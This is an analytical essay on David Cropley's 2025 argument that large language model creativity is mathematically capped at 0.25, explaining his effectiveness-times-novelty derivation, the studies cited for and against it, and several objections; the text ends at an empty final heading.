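# David Cropley's argument that AI creativity is mathematically capped below the professional human level

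## What the study claims and the ideas it uses

David Cropley, professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, argued in November 2025 that the output of a large language model can never be more than modestly creative. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly choosing a next piece of text. On a scale from 0 (no creativity) to 1 (the maximum), Cropley puts an LLM's limit at 0.25, which he equates with the boundary between amateur and professional human work. The figure comes from a short calculation in which a word becomes less unusual as it becomes more fitting for its place. Cropley thinks the limit follows from how LLMs work, so a larger model of the same design would not exceed it. In a press release, he says that expert-level creativity would need a "new architecture" (University of South Australia,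 2025).

Cropley has made a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. The abstract of the preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, sets the limit at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity. In the press release, he says that AI's creative capacity "is capped at the level of an average human". The abstract's limit is higher, since the best amateurs write better than most people, and a language model could do the same without exceeding it. He also says in the release that an LLM "will always produce something average", which describes every output, whereas a cap rules out only the best ones. The abstract is more carefully worded, so it is the better version to judge his argument by.

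### Publication and author

Cropley's article, "'The Cat Sat on the …?' Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity", appeared in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* on 11 November 2025, according to Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*. The university's release followed on 21 November. On 24 November, the psychology news site PsyPost published a detailed account of the argument, Dolan's (2025) *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*. Cropley's staff profile, Adelaide University's *David Cropley*, lists the article as nine pages long, in volume 59, issue 4 (2025). News stories from 2026 that report the claim are about this same paper.

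The paper, which Cropley wrote alone, is theoretical. In the abstract, he says that the creativity of a model's output can be calculated *ex ante*, before anyone has read it, from the mechanism that produces it. Dolan calls the work a theoretical analysis and adds that Cropley cites other researchers' experiments in support. Live Science reports that he applied a definition of creativity "to the outputs of various large language models", which could give the impression that he collected stories from several programs and had judges mark them.

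If the reasoning in Cropley's derivation holds, newer models cannot make it obsolete as long as they work by the same mechanism. But the conclusion depends on the premises, and one clear case of a model producing professional-level creative work on its own would show that at least one of them is wrong. The model would have to do the work alone because, by Dolan's account, the analysis covers only what a model produces autonomously, leaving aside the editing and elaborate prompting by which a person might improve the result.

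Cropley came to the question from engineering and measurement. He took his doctorate at the University of South Australia in 1997 and became a full professor there in 2018, according to his author page at The Conversation. The university has since merged into Adelaide University, where he holds the same title. One of his earliest publications is a two-part article on the theory of measurement, and much of his later work is about how to score the creativity of a product and how much expertise the scorer needs. He is also known for research on "malevolent creativity", the inventiveness of criminals and terrorists.

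Cropley has also studied AI before. In 2022 he and Rebecca Marrone published a method for scoring the creativity of drawings automatically with a neural network. In 2023 he wrote a paper on how ChatGPT did on the Divergent Association Task, a test that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible, and in 2025 he co-wrote a study of whether ChatGPT makes its users more creative. The university presents the 0.25 paper, unlike these, as the first formal calculation of AI creativity from the internal mechanics of the models.

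### The standard definition of creativity

The calculation starts from what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which says that a creative product must be both original and effective. Original means new, unusual or surprising, and effective means that the product works or suits its purpose. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out the definition and its history in a short 2012 article, crediting Morris Stein with an early statement of it in 1953. Their article is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026), so Cropley's starting point is about as orthodox as any in the field.

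ASCD's *Fundamentals of Creativity* (2013), an article for teachers by the creativity psychologists Ronald Beghetto and James Kaufman, illustrates the definition with a science fair. A teacher asks pupils to pose a hypothesis, gather evidence and judge whether the evidence supports it. One pupil repeats a class experiment on the acidity of soft drinks, which meets every requirement but contains no idea of the pupil's own. Another performs an interpretive dance of mitosis (cell division), which is original but has no hypothesis or evidence. Neither project is creative under the definition, because a creative project would carry the pupil's own idea and still be a piece of science.

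Cropley calculates a product's creativity score by multiplying its effectiveness (E) by its novelty (N, another word for originality). A zero for either gives a zero overall, which fits the definition's requirement that a creative product be both original and useful. Kim and Runco point out that if the two scores are added instead, an aeroplane made of cinder blocks can earn a high mark for originality alone.

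However, the definition includes no formula for combining originality and effectiveness, and Kim and Runco describe a field still divided between adding and multiplying them. The philosopher Margaret Boden and the psychologist Dean Simonton both treat surprise as a third requirement. So agreement that creative work is "original and effective" does not imply agreement on any particular formula, including Cropley's.

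The definition also limits Cropley to judging products. Psychologists also study creative people, their mental processes, and the surroundings that help or hinder them, but Dolan reports that Cropley left these out because a program has no personality traits and no experience of a workplace culture. On this approach, whether a poem is creative doesn't depend on what went on in its maker, so Cropley doesn't need to settle whether a machine can have intentions. Cropley claims that language models fall short even when people judge them only by their output.

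### The Four C model

A score of 0.25 means little until someone says what kind of human work it corresponds to. For this Cropley uses the Four C model, which Kaufman and Beghetto proposed in 2009. (Kaufman is also a frequent co-author of Cropley's.) Researchers had been working with two levels, the creativity of everyday life and the creativity of people who transform a field. Kaufman and Beghetto thought that too coarse, and their model has four:

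| Level | Kind of creativity | Example from education |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-c | Personal: new and meaningful to the person who has the idea | A seven-year-old's fresh insight into how to solve a maths problem |
| Little-c | Everyday: other people can recognise it as creative | A school class that combines study of a historical event with local histories from older residents |
| Pro-c | Professional: expert work in a field | The "flipped classroom" of the teachers Aaron Sams and Jonathan Bergmann |
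| Big-C | Historic: work that becomes legendary | Maria Montessori's approach to early childhood education |

These examples come from ASCD. Beghetto and Kaufman also follow one activity, writing science fiction, through all four levels, which is more useful for understanding Cropley's claim. A child enters a story in a school contest. The judges find it ordinary, but it counts as mini-c because the ideas are the child's own and mean something to him. Another child's story wins first prize. It counts as little-c because it shows unusual originality and quality for a pupil of that age, though no science fiction magazine would print it. Published work by an expert author is Pro-c, and the work of writers such as Mary Shelley and H. G. Wells is Big-C.

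In fiction, the line between little-c and Pro-c falls roughly where magazine editors would start to accept stories. Under Cropley's ceiling, a language model working alone could win the school contest and perhaps many adult amateur contests, but its stories would reach only about that level.

The model describes how people develop as well as what they produce. Beghetto and Kaufman say that moving from little-c to Pro-c takes years of deliberate practice, and that few children will ever do it. They describe the levels with words and examples, not scores, so Cropley himself chose which level 0.25 corresponds to, and his choice is open to dispute.

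### How a language model writes

A language model handles text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Its vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given some text, the model computes a next-token probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is the probability it assigns to that token coming next. The program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Generating a 500-word story takes several hundred rounds.

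"Everything before it" includes the user's request and whatever the model has already written. Given only "The cat sat on the", a model will probably rate "mat" highly. If a paragraph about a plumber's untidy van comes first, "wrench" may become a reasonable candidate.

Once the program has computed the probabilities, it uses a separate rule to pick a token. The simplest rule, called greedy decoding, is to always take the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same text each time. The alternative is sampling, in which the program draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. A token with a probability of 4% then comes up about four times in a hundred.

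Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For any other temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Temperatures below 1 widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and temperatures above 1 narrow it. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Tim Sandle of the news site Digital Journal explains that low settings give safer, more conventional text, while high settings give more varied, less predictable text.

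The table shows the effect on Cropley's example. The probabilities are made up, and the table includes only six possible endings to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Next token after "The cat sat on the" | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 77.1% | 50% | 32.8% |
| floor | 12.3% | 20% | 20.7% |
| bed | 6.9% | 15% | 17.9% |
| roof | 3.1% | 10% | 14.7% |
| piano | 0.5% | 4% | 9.3% |
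| wrench | 0.03% | 1% | 4.6% |

Greedy decoding would give "mat" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 gives "mat" in about half of all runs and "wrench" in one run out of a hundred. At temperature 2, "wrench" appears about once in 22 runs, and at 0.5 about once in 3,200. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so "piano" never becomes more likely than "mat". Temperature also changes the probabilities without regard to meaning. A higher setting raises the chances of both "piano", which might begin an interesting story, and "wrench", which probably would not, only because both were unlikely.

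The small chances of sampling a less likely token add up over a longer text. If the most likely token has a probability of 80% at each of 100 steps, the chance that sampling picks it every time is 0.8 to the power of 100, or about one in five billion. A long sampled passage will therefore almost certainly include at least one less likely token. Each such token changes the text the model uses to calculate what comes next, so two runs of the same request can produce quite different texts.

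Dolan describes next-token prediction as "transparent and deterministic". That is fair for calculating the probabilities, since in principle the same text always yields the same ones, but wrong for choosing the next token whenever the program samples. Dolan also reports that Cropley's analysis assumes "greedy decoding or simple sampling", which differ greatly in how much they let a model surprise its reader. He expects changes of temperature to move the ceiling only slightly, and leaves the matter to future research.

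The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text and adjust it step by step to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A model at this stage continues text in the style of its training text. If it gives "mat" a probability of 50%, that is roughly an estimate of how often "mat" would come next in similar writing.

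Post-training comes after that first pass and changes what the model tends to write. Developers may train it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the training makes those with high marks more probable. The marks can come from people who compare answers, from another model that imitates their preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs or a proof is valid. The finished model still writes one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but these now reflect what earned high marks as well as what people usually write. This can push a model towards the safe, agreeable answers that most raters like, or towards answers that are rare in the original text, if those answers earn high marks. Several creativity researchers worry that favouring safe answers leads to sameness. Dolan lists as an open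 question whether reinforcement learning could give novelty more weight without a loss of coherence.

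## Cropley's case for a ceiling

Cropley's score multiplies effectiveness by novelty (C = E × N), so a product must be high in both to score well. He argues that a language model can raise one only by lowering the other. Dolan illustrates this with the sentence in the paper's title. Ending "The cat sat on the" with "mat" is effective because it is grammatical and makes sense, but it is also what everyone expects. "Red wrench" or "growling cloud" would surprise a reader but probably make the sentence nonsense.

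### The trade-off

The example depends on a claim about how language models choose words. To write something effective, a model has to select words with a high probability of fitting the context, but a highly probable word is also, almost by definition, an expected one. As the next-token probability rises, the word therefore becomes more effective and less novel. Cropley thinks he can calculate a model's creativity in advance because the model computes this probability for every token, whereas nobody can read the probability of a novelist's next word from the novelist's brain.

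The idea of such a trade-off is older than Cropley's paper. *The Creative Frontier of Generative AI* (Mukherjee, 2023) attributed hallucinations, the false or random statements that models sometimes produce, to favouring novelty over usefulness. Mukherjee sought the best balance between the two, with human creativity as the blueprint, whereas Cropley asks how much creativity even the best balance would allow.

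Some evidence supports the trade-off. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examines n-gram novelty, a measure of how many of a text's short word sequences do not appear in a large body of earlier writing. Expert readers closely read and judged passages. In the models' writing, high n-gram novelty often went with text that made less sense in its context, as Cropley's argument would predict.

In *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (2024), Sun, Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole ideas. They gave creative tasks to five language models and to 467 applicants for a master's programme in China. One task asked for ways to keep warm on a desert island, and another asked for ways to pick fruit from a tall tree there. Trained judges rated each idea's novelty and usefulness. Among the models' ideas, the correlation between the two ratings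 was −0.43 for keeping warm and −0.81 for picking fruit, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which usefulness falls as novelty rises. Because of this trade-off, the researchers multiplied the two ratings to score each idea's creativity, as Cropley does.

### The calculation

To get a number from the trade-off, Cropley needs an equation for how much novelty falls as effectiveness rises. Dolan reports that Cropley uses a "linear approximation" in which novelty (N) is the inverse of effectiveness (E). "Inverse" must mean N = 1 − E here, because under N = 1/E the product N × E would equal 1 for every word and have no peak. Under N = 1 − E, novelty falls from 1 for a word that doesn't fit at all to 0 for a word that fits perfectly.

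Putting this into the formula for creativity gives:

C = E × N = E(1 − E) = E − E²

The slope of this curve is 1 − 2E, which is positive when E is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. So C rises until E reaches 0.5 and then falls. At the peak N is also 0.5, and C is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same result follows without calculus, by completing the square:

E − E² = 0.25 − (E − 0.5)²

A squared number is never negative, so C can't be more than 0.25, and it equals 0.25 only when E is 0.5.

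| Effectiveness (E) | Novelty (N = 1 − E) | Creativity (C = E × N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A cliché that fits very well (E = 0.9) scores the same as a nearly random word (E = 0.1). The curve is quite flat near the top, where any E between 0.4 and 0.6 scores at least 0.24, so a model already close to an even balance would gain very little by getting closer.

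Cropley's ceiling requires only that E and N never add up to more than 1. Two numbers with a fixed total have their largest product when they are equal, so the product can't exceed 0.25. Words that are both dull and badly chosen would score less than the equation N = 1 − E gives, but they don't change the maximum. Bad writing by a model is therefore no evidence against him. The ceiling would rise quickly if the sum could exceed 1, reaching 0.36 at a sum of 1.2 and 0.49 at 1.4.

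Dolan also extends the argument from single words to whole texts, or "output", without saying how the word scores combine. The simplest way would be to average them. If no word in a story scores more than 0.25, the story's average can't either. But treating a story as exactly as creative as its average word is a big assumption, since much of what readers find original in fiction is in the plot or the premise.

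### Why humans could score higher

Cropley does not assume that novelty in human work has to fall as effectiveness rises. Dolan gives the example of a masterpiece, which is both highly unusual and perfectly executed. If it earned 0.9 for both novelty and effectiveness, its score would be 0.81, more than three times the ceiling for a language model.

Few readers would predict the last word of "The cat sat on the evidence", but the sentence would work well as the first line of a comic detective story. A writer can see that it works without asking how often other people have written it. Cropley thinks a language model can't produce a line like this because its responses come from what it learned in training, which makes them "expected and unsurprising", as he says in the University of South Australia's release.

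But people face a trade-off too. In the fruit-picking task, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between the novelty and usefulness of human ideas, about the same as for the models' ideas in the keeping-warm task. Both people and models also tended to offer more novel but less useful ideas later in their lists. Because both face the trade-off, Cropley has to claim that it is a strict rule for models but only a tendency for people, which the best human work escapes.

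The correlations don't show a strict rule for models. A correlation of −0.43 means that a straight line accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings, and even −0.81 leaves about a third unexplained, so there is plenty of room for some ideas to do well on both. The strict rule comes from the equation N = 1 − E, so that is the step to examine most closely.

### What a score of 0.25 means

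According to Dolan, Cropley compared the 0.25 limit with established data on human creative performance and placed it at the boundary between little-c (everyday) and Pro-c (professional) creativity. This puts the two lower levels, mini-c and little-c, in the bottom quarter of the scale and professional and historic work in the other three quarters. If the four levels took up equal parts of the scale, 0.25 would instead mark the boundary between mini-c and little-c, and a model could not produce even good amateur work.

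I think the higher placement is more plausible, because multiplying two fractions makes scores look low. A product with half marks for both effectiveness and novelty could reasonably be described as decent amateur work, but it scores only 0.25. Even a product with 0.7 for both scores only 0.49.

The placement works less well for professional work that is skilled but conventional. An episode of a long-running detective series might deserve 0.9 for effectiveness and 0.2 for novelty, which multiply to 0.18. That is below Cropley's line, though its writer is a professional in the ordinary sense. So even if the ceiling is real, a model might match the scores of some work that people do for a living. More original professionals would still score above the ceiling, and the release is mainly about them. It names playwrights, authors, songwriters, artists and scriptwriters.

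### The supporting percentiles

Cropley also cites experiments by other researchers, in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Dolan doesn't name the experiments, but they may include work by Sun and colleagues, whose results fall in the same range.

Sun and colleagues gave people and models 13 tasks. Besides the desert island problems, these included improving a bicycle, promoting a water-saving app, advertising a robot companion for the elderly and writing very short stories from keywords or emojis. Five judges rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. On average the five models ranked at the 46th percentile. Claude and GPT-4 did best, at the 52nd, followed by SparkDesk at the 44th, Qwen at the 42nd and GPT-3.5 at the 37th.

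The overall average hides large differences between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Average percentile of the five models |
|---|---|
| Problem solving | 59th |
| Divergent thinking (producing many varied ideas) | 55th |
| Creative writing | 25th |

None of these three figures is between 40 and 50. The models did better than the typical applicant at two kinds of task and much worse at the third. A single limit on creativity doesn't explain that difference, though Cropley could reply that a ceiling doesn't determine how far below it a model will score.

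That reply also shows why the percentiles are weak support for him. They describe average performance, whereas a ceiling limits the best a model can do. Sun and colleagues pooled all the answers and looked at the ten or so best for each task. Models wrote about a third of these top answers. When the task was to write a story from three keywords, models wrote 79% of the top answers, and GPT-4 wrote most of those. People wrote most of the best answers in the other writing tasks.

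These results don't show that the models perform at a professional level. The applicants were mostly in their twenties, had at least a bachelor's degree, and were applying to a social science programme with no formal training in creativity. They had five to ten minutes for each piece. An amateur could beat most of them at writing a very short story, so the study can't show whether a model could exceed the limit Cropley proposes.

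The results are also old, since the researchers collected the models' answers between April and June 2023, more than two years before Cropley's article appeared. GPT-4 ranked 15 percentile points above GPT-3.5, and Sun and colleagues expected later models to do better still. Cropley's theory is compatible with such progress as long as it stops at the boundary of professional work. Testing the theory would require checking whether newer models stop improving as they get near that boundary.

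In Cropley's 2023 study, listed by Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had higher average scores than people on the Divergent Association Task. This appears to conflict with his case for a ceiling, but the test rewards words for being unrelated to one another and requires little usefulness, so it measures little besides novelty. Cropley has never denied that a model can be novel if it doesn't also have to be effective.

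### Simplifications and exclusions

The straight line is a simplification, which Dolan reports among the paper's limitations. Information theory normally measures how unexpected an event is by the logarithm of its probability. On that measure, a one-in-10,000 word is twice as surprising as a one-in-100 word. If novelty is instead 1 minus the probability, the two words score almost the same, 0.9999 and 0.99. A different curve would generally give a different peak, so the figure of 0.25 could be wrong even if the trade-off is real.

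Cropley also assumes greedy decoding or simple sampling, and leaves open whether temperature could shift the ceiling slightly. Strictly, the formula rules this out, because E(1 − E) is never above 0.25, whichever word the program picks. If temperature did shift the ceiling, the equation would be only approximately right.

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and their results broadly support the view that temperature has little effect on creativity. GPT-3.5 tended to be more creative at 1 than at 0, but GPT-4 showed no clear pattern, and the best setting differed from task to task. Temperature did change how varied the answers were. At 0, every advert for the robot companion was identical. The researchers concluded that temperature is better understood as a control for diversity than for creativity.

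Cropley's exclusion of human editing seems fair, since an editor may be the source of whatever is good in the result. His exclusion of prompting is less clearly fair. Simply asking for originality doesn't seem to do much. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with and without such a request and found a significant difference in only one task. But they also list a 2023 experiment by Summers-Stay, Lukin and Voss in which GPT-3 brainstormed ideas and selected among them in separate phases, and did better than the human average at thinking of unusual uses for objects.

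In a procedure like that, the person supplies a method and the model supplies the ideas. A program could send the same series of prompts without a person involved. If Cropley's ceiling doesn't cover this case, it limits only a model's single attempt at a task, not everything a language model can do without human help.

### The abstract and the press release

The University of South Australia's press release makes several claims, some stronger and some weaker than the single limit claimed in the abstract of *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*. The table shows what a model would have to produce on its own to refute each claim.

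| Claim | Where it appears | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is the boundary between amateur and professional creativity | Abstract | A work clearly at a professional level |
| Models will never rival the most creative individuals | Release | A work as original as those of the best human creators |
| Creative capacity is "capped at the level of an average human" | Release | A work clearly better than the average person's |
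| A model "will always produce something average" | Release | A work clearly above or below average |

The last two were doubtful before the article came out. GPT-4's keyword stories were among the best of several hundred written by graduates and models, which is hard to call average. Those stories don't contradict the claim in the abstract.

Cropley also says in the release that typically 60% of people are below average in creativity, which is possible if a few very creative people pull the average up. He uses this to explain why so many people are impressed by ChatGPT, while highly creative people notice its weaknesses. But it also puts the average at about the 60th percentile, so a model "capped at the level of an average human" could be more creative than 60% of people, which sounds rather different from the headline claim.

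Cropley's wording is strongest when he compares LLMs with skilled people. He says that a skilled writer, artist or designer can "occasionally" produce something truly original and effective, but "An LLM never will." By saying "occasionally", he concedes that most of what skilled people make is not at that level. A fair comparison would therefore set a professional's best work against a model's best work, each chosen from many attempts. The formula supports "never" in that comparison because it limits every attempt, but the percentile studies don't support it.

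Cropley says the limit holds "under current design principles" and that expert-level creativity would take a new architecture "capable of generating ideas not tied to past statistical patterns". In computing, "architecture" usually means a network's internal layout, but his calculation uses only next-token probabilities and how the program picks from them. A network with a completely new layout would have the same ceiling if it still picked tokens this way, so the change he has in mind must be in how a system produces text.

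The phrase "past statistical patterns" also concerns training. If reinforcement learning could make a model's text more novel without making it less coherent, and so raise the sum of E and N above 1, the model could exceed 0.25 with the same network and the same word-by-word writing. Cropley would then be wrong that only a new architecture can exceed the limit.

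## Objections to the derivation

Experiments give Cropley's trade-off some support, but a trade-off alone doesn't produce the figure of 0.25. Calculating that figure requires an exact equation, and equating it with a level of human work requires a further reason. Direct criticism of the paper so far seems to have appeared outside academic journals, mostly in online discussion and press interviews. Some of it is right, and research on measuring creativity provides evidence that these critics didn't use.

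### From a trade-off to an equation

According to Ukv, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, Cropley argues that novelty "can be expressed as one minus the Effectiveness" because the two are negatively correlated. But a negative correlation doesn't determine how fast novelty falls as effectiveness rises, or how much novelty remains when a word fits perfectly. Ukv raised this basic problem in a thread about Dolan's article.

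Novelty could fall from 1 to 0 along many curves. One family is N = 1 − E^k, where k is any positive number and Cropley's straight line is the case k = 1. With a larger k, novelty stays high until a word fits very well and then drops steeply. The creativity score becomes E − E^(k+1), which peaks where E^k = 1/(k + 1).

| k | Effectiveness at the peak | Novelty at the peak | Highest creativity score |
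|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

As Cropley says, novelty falls whenever effectiveness rises on all four curves, but the ceiling on creativity can range from 0.15 to 0.72. A work that scores 0.9 for both qualities has a creativity of 0.81, which is not far above the top of that range.

Cropley could answer that a straight line is the natural assumption when nobody knows the true curve, and Dolan lists it among the paper's simplifications. The ceiling could also be lower than Cropley claims, if k is below 1. But nobody has estimated the error in this approximation, so the straight line is a poor basis for saying that a model will never do something.

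Measurements of the trade-off don't justify the derivation's straight line. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six fairly small models the Alternative Uses Test, a standard exercise in creativity research that asks for creative uses of everyday objects such as a brick or a paperclip. Online participants rated the answers for originality, surprise and utility from 0 to 100. They rated turning a book into a planter, for example, well above their own average for originality and slightly below it for utility. The study mainly tested a way of adjusting a model's internal weights to make it more original, but it also analyzed answers from the unadjusted models. In those answers, utility had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise.

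The equation N = 1 − E implies a correlation of −1, at which no answer would be above average for both originality and utility, however many the models gave. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.49 means that about one answer in six is above average for both, and about one in 250 is at least a standard deviation above average for both.

The true relationship may be stronger than −0.49, because disagreement among raters tends to weaken a correlation. In chemistry, where software can do the scoring, *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports correlations of −0.75 between novelty and validity and −0.70 between novelty and the rate of success at the task. These correlations are strong and support Cropley's view that the tension is real and fairly general, but they are still some way from −1.

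Even a correlation of exactly −1 wouldn't establish Cropley's equation. Suppose novelty fell only from 1 to 0.5 as effectiveness rose from 0 to 1, so that N = 1 − E/2. The correlation would still be −1, but a word that fitted perfectly would have a novelty of 0.5 and a creativity score of 0.5. The curve with k = 10 gives a correlation of about −0.66 if the effectiveness scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That is close to the measured values, but the curve's ceiling is 0.72, while Cropley's is 0.25. So we can't infer from correlations of this size which ceiling is right.

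There is also some evidence that the two qualities can vary separately. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) measured how varied a model's answers were and how well they fulfilled the task, and found the two measures "empirically separable" in three quite different domains. This counts only somewhat against a fixed equation, because a varied set of answers is not the same as a novel answer.

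### Whether training can improve both

If effectiveness and novelty always add up to 1, no kind of training can raise both. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. The researchers had models continue a children's story, write a line of poetry to instructions, and solve a practical problem with unusual tools. GPT-4o rated the quality of each answer, and the researchers measured originality as the share of short word sequences that did not appear in the tested model's training text.

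Raising the temperature mostly increased originality and reduced quality, as Cropley would expect. Prompts that asked for novelty had a similar effect. But a post-trained version of the model OLMo-7B was better than the original on both measures in all three tasks. The table gives originality for six-word sequences.

| Task | Measure | Before post-training | After post-training | Human-written answers |
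|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Quality | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Story | Originality | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Poetry | Quality | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Poetry | Originality | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Tool use | Quality | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Tool use | Originality | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Most of these pairs add up to more than 1, but that by itself is weak evidence against Cropley, because the sum depends on how originality is measured. Counting four-word sequences instead lowers the post-trained model's originality in poetry from 0.87 to 0.40, and the sum from 1.48 to 1.02. The fact that both scores rose together is more informative.

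Cropley could reasonably reply that his ceiling requires only that the two scores never add up to more than 1, so a poor model could improve on both until it reached that limit, and that OLMo-7B started well below it. The comparison is also narrow, with a single pair of small models and a machine judge whose scores correlated only moderately with people's (between 0.53 and 0.62). When Schapiro and colleagues tried to steer models towards originality, the answers became less useful, and the 15% gain in originality, surprise and utility combined was not statistically significant. It does look hard to improve both qualities at once, but that difficulty doesn't establish the fixed limit in Cropley's formula.

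### Multiplying or averaging

The figure of 0.25 also depends on multiplying the two scores. Kim and Runco, who don't discuss Cropley's paper, object that a product with half marks for both qualities ends up in the bottom quarter of the scale. They prefer the geometric mean, which is the square root of E × N. It still gives zero if either quality is missing, but half marks for both give 0.5. If N = 1 − E, the ceiling rises to 0.5. Kim and Runco also allow unequal weights, and suggest 70% for utility and 30% for originality as an example for an East Asian setting. With those weights, the ceiling would be 0.54.

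I don't think this objection weakens the idea of a ceiling much. With equal weights, taking the square root changes the scores but not the order of the works. If professional work begins at 0.25 on Cropley's scale, it begins at 0.5 on the new one, and the model's ceiling is still at that boundary. The objection does show that 0.25 has no meaning apart from the scale, and a press release that reported a ceiling of 0.5 for the same models would have sounded much less damning.

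### Probability and fit

Cropley derives the trade-off between effectiveness and novelty from next-token probabilities rather than from people's judgments. This raises another problem, because a probability does not measure how well a word fits.

Suppose a story begins "The new lighthouse keeper was called", and a thousand names would do equally well. If a model makes them equally likely, each has a probability of 0.001. If we take that probability as the name's effectiveness, every name is almost completely ineffective, though any of them would be fine. If we instead measure effectiveness relative to the most likely name, all thousand are fully effective, but N = 1 − E then makes their novelty zero. The creativity score is close to zero either way.

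Low probability is also an unreliable guide to novelty. A word may be improbable because it is surprising, or only because many other words were acceptable. Few readers would find the name "Margaret" original just because the model had 999 alternatives. Synonyms cause the same problem: if "sofa", "couch" and "settee" split the probability of one idea, each word looks more unusual than the idea is.

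Bad writing leaves the ceiling where it is, so the cases that matter are words that are both improbable and good. An older formula in creativity research makes room for exactly those. Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* (2021) describes how scientists come up with ideas and gives each idea three numbers. The first is *p*, the probability that the scientist thinks of it at the start. The others are *u*, how useful it turns out to be, and *v*, how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness. The creativity of the idea is then:

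c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

In Simonton's formula, originality is one minus a probability, *p*, much as it is for Cropley, but usefulness is a separate number, *u*. In one of his examples, *p* is 0.2, *u* is 0.8 and a third factor, for surprise, is 0.5, which gives a creativity of 0.32. Without the surprise factor, the score would be 0.64.

Simonton's account also suggests that Cropley's equation would be true if someone already knew exactly how useful an idea was. The more a rational person knows in advance about an idea's usefulness, the more closely *p* should match *u*, because they think at once of ideas they know will work and don't bother with those they know will fail. With perfect knowledge, *p* equals *u*, so originality is exactly one minus usefulness. This is expertise, as when a mathematician applies a known method to a familiar equation, and Simonton gives it a creativity score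 of zero because nothing in it is surprising. In these terms, Cropley treats every choice a language model makes as the routine work of an expert.

Cropley might reply that a language model picks each word from its probabilities alone, so it can't favour a good but improbable word over a bad one that is equally improbable. This is his best argument, and it is largely right about any single choice of word. It is less convincing about where the probabilities come from, because post-training can lead a model to give a high probability to something that people seldom write.

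A word could be predictable for the model and still new to its readers. *Creative Priming* (2026) raises the question "novel to whom?" and uses Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever produced them and ideas that are new in history. It measures originality by how far an answer lies from a reference set of answers, and it measures quality separately. Cropley's calculation measures novelty only by how improbable a word is for the model that wrote it. But he seems to have human readers in mind when he calls the output "expected and unsurprising".

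### Words and whole works

People judge whole stories and designs rather than individual tokens, and it isn't clear how a limit on tokens would limit the whole. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes how each token depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the preceding tokens. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of 0.5 to the power of 200, or about 6 × 10^-61.

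That number is the same for a good poem and a dull complaint. Cropley's formula would therefore give both a novelty of almost 1, an effectiveness of almost 0, and almost no creativity. Nearly every text of any substantial length would get the same result.

Averaging the tokens' scores makes the answer less absurd but no better. Each token with a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the poem and the complaint would both reach the maximum. A text in which one token had a probability of 0.01 and the other 199 had a probability of 0.9 would average about 0.09, whether the unlikely token introduced a brilliant premise that the rest of the text developed or was a mistake that the rest worked around.

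Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) suggests, in the sober prose of an economic pamphlet, that the Irish poor sell their children as food for the rich. Much of its force comes from how conventional the sentences are. Most of them would score low on a measure that rated originality one word at a time, and the score would not reflect the idea that made the essay famous.

Padmakumar and colleagues' figures show the same thing on a small scale. In the children's stories by the post-trained OLMo model, 17% of four-word sequences were absent from the training text, as were 42% of five-word sequences and 68% of six-word sequences. The figures measure only wording, a shallow kind of originality, but even that grows as ordinary words combine. There is no obvious reason why plots and arguments should be different.

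If a story's novelty came from its improbable tokens, a higher temperature should make stories much more novel. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this by having a model write stories from the same prompt at different temperatures, and found only a weak correlation between temperature and novelty.

A limit on individual tokens does not by itself limit whole works. Cropley could correctly point out that a language model can put an idea into a text only by choosing tokens, but a few unlikely tokens may be enough to introduce an unusual premise, which quite predictable ones can then develop. He would have to show that the novelty and effectiveness of a *whole story* also add up to no more than 1, and Dolan's account contains no such step.

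### Applying the same rule to people

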